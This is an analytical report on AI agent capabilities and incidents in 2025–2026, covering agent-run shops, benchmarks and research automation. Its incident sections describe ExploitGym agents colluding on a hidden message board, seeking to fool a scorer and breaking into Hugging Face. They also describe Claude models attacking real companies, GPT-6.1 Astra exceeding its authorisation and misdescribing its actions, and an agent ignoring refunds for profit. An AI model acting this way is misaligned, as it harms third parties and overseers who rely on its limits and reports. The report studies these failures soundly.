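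Slow progress here is puzzling, because success is usually easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item has arrived from an online shop. Patel argues that fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that developers can repeat it cheaply, many times, from exactly the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have them all try to add the same feature. But if a thousand agents practised the checkout on Amazon's website, Amazon would detect and block them.

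Developers can build copies of websites and applications for AI systems to practise on, but this still takes a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once coding agents can build the copies. He also mentions other causes of the delay in computer use, such as a shortage of good visual training data and the space that video takes in the context window.

Copies won't help with everything. A lawyer can't rerun a trial a thousand times with one argument changed to find out why she won, and the verdict may come months after the decision that mattered. People still learn from such experience. Patel concludes that models' underlying weakness is how much practice they need during training, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

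Other evidence is compatible with this but doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But tasks in both fields are also easy to repeat, so progress in them doesn't show which property matters more. Computer use separates the two properties, though its visual demands complicate the comparison. A developer could test the explanation by training agents on copies of some applications and comparing their progress on those applications with their progress on similar, uncopied ones.

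### What a horizon leaves out

A short horizon shows that something goes wrong on longer tasks, but not which ability is at fault. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady growth in horizons follows almost automatically from fitting this kind of curve to successive models that each solve a few more tasks. That overstates the case, since the curve doesn't determine how many more tasks each new model will solve or when developers will release it. But a horizon does summarize scores, like the total on a test battery, so two agents could have the same horizon even if one rarely made mistakes and the other made many and corrected them.

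Measuring tasks by human time also combines different kinds of difficulty. A task may take a person eight hours because it involves a lot of routine work or because the solution depends on an idea that takes all day to find. Both count as eight-hour tasks on the curve.

Researchers can learn more by removing one ability and measuring the horizon again. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers' median forecast had been that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The result suggests that the network can do quite a lot before it writes anything down. It doesn't show how much written reasoning adds, because these tasks differ from METR's. Testing Astra with and without written reasoning on the same tasks would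 show the difference.

Such a comparison on METR's original suite would provide little evidence about continual learning. The suite's designers made each task self-contained so that people and agents could start without knowing the project. An agent therefore never needs anything it learned from an earlier task, and a model could reach a time horizon of one month on tasks like these without retaining anything it learned during a month of work.

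## Trials of agents in shops, games and paid work

Running a shop differs from METR's self-contained tasks because earlier decisions affect later ones. A shopkeeper who spends too much on drinks on Monday has less money for snacks on Thursday. Since 2025, companies have given agents ongoing jobs like this, some in simulations and some with real customers.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), who run the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, deliberately chose an easy business for *Vending-Bench*. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. It had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and instruct a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to fill the machine. Each step was simple, so failures would mostly reflect trouble staying on course over a long job.

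Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, so its instructions to fill the machine failed. It also misread the rule that the business would fail after ten days of unpaid fees as a limit of ten days without sales. It announced that it was closing the business and, after the $2 fee continued, tried to contact the FBI.

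Memory limits are a plausible cause of the failures, because the harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens. Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits were not the cause, because they found no clear link between when this window filled up and when a run failed. But their finding rules out only the simplest explanation, that runs fail when the window fills. Once the window is full, the model loses something at every step, and the loss may not matter until weeks later. Sonnet could also store information, but it wrote itself a long summary every day and never looked one up. Correcting the delivery date and rerunning the failed days would be a stronger test of what went wrong.

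### Claude's office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs next had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the trial, describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop. They also acted as its wholesaler, but Claudius was not told that.

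Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Another employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius accepted the point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

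On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this. Some of what Claudius had been told about its setup was false. For example, it had been told it was using email, but its messages went through Slack.

Anthropic suggested that Claudius lacked tools, had trouble with memory, and was too willing to agree because developers train Claude to be helpful. Either of the last two could explain why the discounts returned. Claudius may have lost the record of its decision to end them, or it may have still had the record and agreed to the next customer's request anyway. An investigator could tell which by checking whether the decision was in the context window when Claudius issued the next code.

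The original simulation could not have exposed this willingness to agree, because a formula decided how much its customers bought at a given price and none of them asked for a discount. None of the ten abilities in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues covers refusing a bad offer from a pleasant person. This is the clearest case of a gap that appeared in the trials but not in the tests.

### Repairs to the shop

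Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports a second phase with newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and Andon Labs also changed much of the system around the models.

| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stock list always shows what each item cost | Prevent sales at a loss | Loss-making weeks became rare, but other changes overlapped with this one |
| Claudius must research price and delivery time before it answers a request | Prevent hasty quotes | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
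| A second agent acts as chief executive | Reduce discounts and gifts | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled |
| A separate agent designs and sells custom clothing and other branded goods | Let Claudius concentrate on food and drink | Many of its products made a profit |

The research rule was among the most effective changes. Anthropic compares it to the checklists companies use to protect human employees from common mistakes. If people need such rules too, some of Claudius's early failures came from how the shop was organised, and a clever new manager without procedures might have made a few of the same mistakes.

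The chief executive agent helped much less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the agent. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of its weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, eventually exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Other mistakes persisted. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Both laws are well documented, so the models' training data probably covered them. The likelier fault is that the models didn't recognise when the laws applied, as with the commercial models that failed to use Newton's law on unlabelled forces.

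The shop clearly improved, but it is unclear how much of that came from the model. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, tools and instructions in overlapping stages, without keeping a second shop on the old setup for comparison. Testing the new model with the old tools, and the old model with the new tools, would have helped separate their effects. The customers' behavior had also changed, because Anthropic's employees were getting tired of trying to cheat the shop, so Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock.

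### Sorting the causes

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* records more than $14,000 in sales but no meaningful profit for any agent, even though staff regularly stepped in. The report includes excerpts from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which let readers distinguish several kinds of fault.

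One fault lay mainly in the harness, which identified Slack users to the agent only by name. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but the sale never went through because a person had to approve the final purchase. A human shopkeeper who saw only the name might also have mistaken the customer for the employee, though the price should have raised doubts.

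It is harder to attribute the "Happy Hour" to the harness. In that episode, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 put everything on sale for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After someone asked whether the offer was financially sound, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, and asked Andon Labs for help. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding agents of their profit goal helped keep them on track. Such a reminder resembles restoring a missing rule and rerunning a step, except that the agent probably had the goal all along and stopped giving it weight.

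Another agent, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a pricing team set its prices. When he asked for the team members' names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names and shouldn't make any up, but then gave him four. As with Napoleon's imaginary South African campaign, there was no fact to retrieve, but here the model's reasoning shows that it had noticed the names were missing before it answered.

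Sometimes a lack of access triggered a fault in the model. Agents couldn't issue refunds and had to wait for Andon Labs to do it. When nobody replied for about half an hour, the chief executive agent filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many useless tasks. A refund tool would have prevented this, but most clerks without one would have asked the customers to wait.

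In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and chooses its goods and prices. It ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Another agent, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. That mistake could have come from a lack of information. But when staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because the fresh ones kept spoiling. The last two mistakes look more like poor practical judgement, since each solved the stated problem but ignored what would happen in the kitchen.

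Successes are hard to credit to an agent when its human operators step in. The café's agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers on its own, according to Fortune (2026). At Andon Market, however, Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day but also sending requests to a human "Board" when tools break or the strategy is unclear. The post replied to someone who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. Outsiders would need such logs to know how much of the shop's performance is due to the agent.

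### Harder simulations

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test that draws on the real shops, adding dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The test lasts a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than the top models do, though it calculated this figure rather than observing human players.

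Scoring agents by their bank balance also rewards bad conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but performed worse. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 had reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. The agent in the office shop, by contrast, gave far too much away. Different models ran the two businesses, so the contrast can't show whether the newer model has better commercial sense or just gives less weight to the customer's wishes.

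Press reports disagreed about which model won. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, while TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won. Both could be right if one very profitable run raised Opus 5's average even though it lost most of the others, which is a risk with only six runs.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a control, which the trials in real shops lacked. It compared agents running 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days with a conventional program that managed stock by fixed rules. The agents started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products, and demand was based on sales records from 99 real machines.

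Each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. A drink that sells for 5 yuan at a 35% margin earns 1.75 yuan, so a visit has to produce 20 extra sales to pay for itself. Visiting all 20 machines every working day would cost 700 yuan a day. But waiting to restock loses sales, because half-empty machines attract fewer customers. New stock takes three days to reach the warehouse, food expires, and the warehouse charges rent on whatever is stored there.

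Four of the five agents did worse than the rule-based program, and the group included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Shi and colleagues attribute this to difficulty identifying possible actions, committing money to stock, and using feedback to improve policies. The agents had a permanent notebook, so having somewhere to store lessons wasn't enough. The result recalls Goertzel and Wigmore's worry that a narrow program will beat an unfinished general system, but it can't show how the agents would compare with a human manager. Shi and colleagues also set some features of the simulation, including how strongly customers react to prices, without checking them against real behaviour.

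### Lost in Pokémon

Role-playing games also test agents on long tasks. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, a 1990s game in which the player explores a map and trains creatures to fight. An older Claude model had failed to leave the first house. On a public stream, the newer model then spent about three days in a single cave, repeatedly going over the same passages. Its harness used compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, so the model could lose track of which exits it had tried.

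Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, had built it a more helpful harness, which read the map from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text. Separate agents planned routes and solved the boulder puzzles. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives 813 hours for the first full run, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and about 406 hours for a second run, during which the harness stayed the same. The changes probably account for much of the difference, but with only one run of each kind, some of it could be luck. Claude had different tools and information, so the two streams don't show which model played better.

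Gemini's run also showed that keeping notes can do harm. The model spent many hours looking for tea, an item the player needs in a later remake but that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Once the mistake was in its goals and summaries, the model kept rereading it, an effect Google calls "context poisoning". Forgetting could explain Claude's trouble in the cave, but a bigger memory would have preserved Gemini's error, so a player also needs to question its own notes. Google also noticed that when the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

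### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on work that freelancers had done for pay, rather than on invented businesses. It contains 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

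In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). That score is older than all five models in the AutoVend trial, so it is a baseline rather than an estimate of what today's agents can do. The comparison also overstates human performance, because every project came with a finished human version and freelancers who failed or gave up were left out.

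The agents' failures included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish work, which may have different causes. An agent that delivers an unplayable video may have had no program to open it with, which is a fault of its tools. If an agent watched its video and didn't notice that half the scenes were missing, the fault is in its perception or judgement. Repeating the failed projects after giving every agent a working video player would help to separate the two.

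### More code, fewer extra releases

Two studies from 2026 looked at software work on a much larger scale than a single shop. One, by He and colleagues, found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per active developer reached 2.09 times its baseline. The other, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised the number of finished versions released to users by only 30%.

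Pull requests are a poor measure of value because a developer can double the count by splitting one change into two, without doing more work. Releases are closer to what users receive, and they grew much less, by about 30%. If coding activity rose by 180%, each release took about 2.15 times as much of it as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

The way a team organises its work could alone produce a gap of this size, even if the model wrote perfect code. Suppose a release used to take 30 days, with 10 for writing code and 20 for deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and testing them. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and the other work still takes 20 days, the release takes about 23.6 days, so the team can ship about 27% more releases.

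The extra code may also be worse or less useful, in which case some of the missing releases reflect a weakness in the models. The maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed their tests, which is evidence for this. If reviewing is the bottleneck, a company that hires more reviewers should soon release more software, but if the code is at fault, the new reviewers will mostly send it back.

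## Incident reports on agents that exceeded their task

The agents in shops and offices mostly failed by doing their jobs badly. In 2026, other agents did things nobody had authorised, including breaking into the computers of organisations unrelated to their work.

On one view, ability and obedience are separate problems, so a developer could build an AGI that still exceeds its task. A skilled burglar is no less intelligent for ignoring the law, and none of the ten abilities in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues covers staying within one's permissions. On the other view, an agent that can't work out what its instructions allow lacks an ability that any competent employee has. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* lists inferring what someone wants from vague instructions, and Google DeepMind's list of faculties includes holding back an unsuitable response.

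The choice depends partly on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines it only by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so a system that commits break-ins could still qualify. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do valuable work better than people, and few employers would value a contractor who broke into another firm to finish a job. The choice also depends on whether an agent fails to recognise a limit or recognises it and carries on, and the 2026 incidents include both.

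### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

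These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them spend six days on its premises. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had already found cheating in its time-horizon tests.

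The trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The attack then developed in four steps:

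1. Agents that were stuck looked for shortcuts, found each other's traces on the server and began to share what they knew.
2. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag without breaking into anything.
3. Some had read the published description of the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.
4. They began looking for a way to fool this check, and broke into Hugging Face in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

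OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flag on the first day and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. If they had known this, they would probably have cheated quietly, and OpenAI might have recorded the result as skill.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. An AI classifier judged this to be the main motive of about 60 of the 100 agents it labeled from the busiest joining time, and finding solutions to be the main motive of about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test, not to harm Hugging Face.

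### What theory had predicted

Developers train a model to get a high score because they can't directly measure what they want. AI researchers have long warned that a system may find a way to raise the score without doing the intended task, a problem they call reward hacking. OpenAI compares the July attack to a case from a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

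The July agents fit this theory in that they pursued a pass mark instead of the skill the test was meant to measure. But they spent days trying to satisfy a scorer that existed only in their reasoning, whereas the boat collected real points.

Their cooperation fits less well, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have used the others' discoveries and given nothing back. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, and some agents even risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Many of these agents thought they had already seen the flag in a way that would disqualify them, so the risk may have seemed small, but that still gave them no selfish reason to help. OpenAI suspects that its agents learned to cooperate in training where they were supposed to work together, and kept doing so in situations where they weren't.

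The agents also accepted orders from each other. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. It apparently didn't understand that the other agent had no authority to lift the limit.

### Fault in the model and fault in the set-up

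OpenAI also made several mistakes. It gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, and had not trained them well enough to stop and report this. It also ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI says its system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI confirms that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.

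These mistakes made the attack possible, but they don't explain why the agents went ahead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of these agents added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Training had probably made matters worse, because OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

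OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This resembles the repair test for missing components, although OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together. The result shows that the set-up has a large effect, but not that the model is sound. If 10% of agents would attack in the original set-up, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.1%, or 20 agents out of 20,000. Even a few agents could matter, because in July one agent's message was enough to start a board that drew in more than a thousand.

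Tighter isolation didn't end the problem either. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused similar work with its most capable models.

### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

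| Model | What it did | What it did when the target began to look real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

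Reward hacking explains little here, because the task was to break in and find the flag. The models did harm partly because they mistook the real world for a test, which is a less familiar problem. In the earlier blackmail experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The correct date probably looked wrong because the model's weights were frozen and its training data ended before then. If so, a lack of up-to-date knowledge about the world contributed directly to a safety failure, which supports the view that keeping within limits depends on general ability.

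Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operations than of alignment. That is fair for the start of each run, since the models had received false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but the company's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

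The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds encouraging, but the three models faced different scenarios and clues, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions. Anthropic could learn more by giving all three the same scenario in a properly sealed environment, once with the original instructions and once with a clear list of permitted targets. If the list prevented the attacks, better instructions would be enough to fix this kind of case, but if a model ignored the list, the fault would lie in the model.

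### Why these counts are not rates

An incident report can prove that a failure is possible, and in these cases the agents' written reasoning shows in detail how it happened. It is much harder to estimate from such a report how common the failure is.

Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. This lowered the apparent rate by a factor of more than 2,000, to one in 120 million. The models had not become safer, but most of the added transcripts probably gave them no opportunity to attack a real company. Neither search measured how often a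 model carries on when it can reach a real system and its task leads there, which would be the useful figure.

The Hugging Face figures have a different problem, which is that they are a weak basis for estimating how often such an attack would begin. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. The 700 attackers also influenced each other, so for this estimate the July attack is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones.

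The evidence on causes is also incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR said after the attack that an investigation should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced their behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI, and they couldn't run the research model themselves. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

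Outside investigators have since gained better access, at least at Anthropic. On 15 October the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish findings about incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. A METR review published five days later still followed older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But they state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

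### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also described its actions less accurately than its predecessor did, which OpenAI classed as deceptive behaviour. Some of the inaccurate accounts could have been mistakes rather than deception, if compaction had removed the details.

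This evidence came from planned tests, unlike the evidence from the break-ins. Testers choose the tasks and count the runs, so they can measure how often a fault occurs. But the press reports of the decision give no rates, so outsiders know only that the model got worse.

GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within its task as it became more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model handled complex tasks better than before, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles.

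Such a trade-off can arise when an agent can't tell ordinary difficulties from limits on what it may do. Suppose it meets 90 difficulties, such as a missing program, and 10 limits, such as an account it has no permission to use. If it pushes through half of all these obstacles without distinguishing between them, it overcomes 45 difficulties and breaks 5 limits. If its developers train it to push through 90%, it overcomes 81 difficulties and breaks 9 limits. An agent that could tell them apart, and respected the limits, would overcome all 90 difficulties without breaking any limits.

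If GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped because it couldn't recognise the limits, it lacked an ability, and progress towards AGI should help. If it recognised them and carried on, as many of the agents did in July, greater ability could make the problem worse. OpenAI could find out by showing the model its own planned actions in a separate session and asking which of them the user had authorised. If it answers correctly but still oversteps, it doesn't need a better understanding of its instructions.

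OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline. By November, people outside the company were testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The ExploitGym experiment had already shown that changing the harness and instructions can suppress this kind of behaviour in an unchanged model, so a new version alone doesn't show that OpenAI has solved the problem.

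## Studies of AI systems doing AI research

When a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra gets worse at something, researchers have to find the cause and a fix, and they increasingly hand parts of that work to agents. The strong form of the claim about early general systems depends on how much those agents contribute. They contribute modestly when they write code for a researcher who already knows what to build, and would contribute much more if they noticed that a component was missing and worked out how to supply it.

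Even when an AI system contributes usefully to research, the next improvement may not take less work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls it a "recursive gain" when a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. If one model needs 1,000 hours of computing to find a better training method and its successor finds a comparable improvement in 800, that is a recursive gain. If the successor needs 1,200 hours, it may still be the better model, but the difficulty of finding improvements has grown faster than its ability to find them.

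### What the developers count

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, or about three quarters of the total hours.

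Hours are a poor guide to who is leading the research. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The published figure doesn't distinguish between supplying a missing password and supplying the idea that made the whole task work.

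Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The August figure covers work that people still supervise, at a level Anthropic calls AL4.

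Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made these ratings. A model might wrongly count a project as led by Claude if the researcher settled the important questions in an unrecorded meeting. Such errors would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February, provided the rating method stayed the same.

METR (2026), an outside organization, had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

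### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no score to improve. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments to write a paper on each question. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference.

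Apart from one bug in the harness, the agents handled all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Among the researchers' collaborators, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

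Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap", since the failure of a few methods is weak evidence that all others would fail.

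AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper, found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

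This suggests that the systems lack research judgement, which includes knowing how much evidence is enough to abandon an idea, which criticism matters most, and when to start again. Research judgement overlaps with metacognition and executive functions, two of the faculties on Google DeepMind's list. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the underlying cause, and some described it instead as a lack of creativity or a tendency to stick with early conclusions.

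Forgetting explains some of the failures. The agents exceeded the page limit and ignored rules they had acknowledged earlier, which the researchers attribute partly to compaction. But forgetting can't easily explain the response to bad reviews, because new reviews kept arriving. The agents also settled on an approach too soon, even with a rule against starting to write for 48 hours unless a second agent rated their exploration as sufficient.

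To check whether the original harness had caused the mistakes, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. The new agent did find a real-world dataset, but it repeated most of the other mistakes. It also spent all of its $3,000 budget in just over two days, while the Opus agents had left more than half of theirs unused.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases might have led the reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but both papers were well below the standard for acceptance, and the agents' own reviewers rejected them too. The results are less informative about newer models such as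 GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers didn't test.

Anthropic has some evidence that models have research judgement. According to gentic.news, the company compared people's choices of the next step in a research session with those of its models. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This may be consistent with the two rejections, because choosing the next step in a session that a person has set up is a smaller decision than throwing away several days' work, and the Opus agents were also good at local corrections, such as rerunning a doubtful experiment.

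### Ten known failures

Agents do much better when someone has already defined the problem and built a way to score the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination and failing to signal uncertainty.

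For each failure, the process was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
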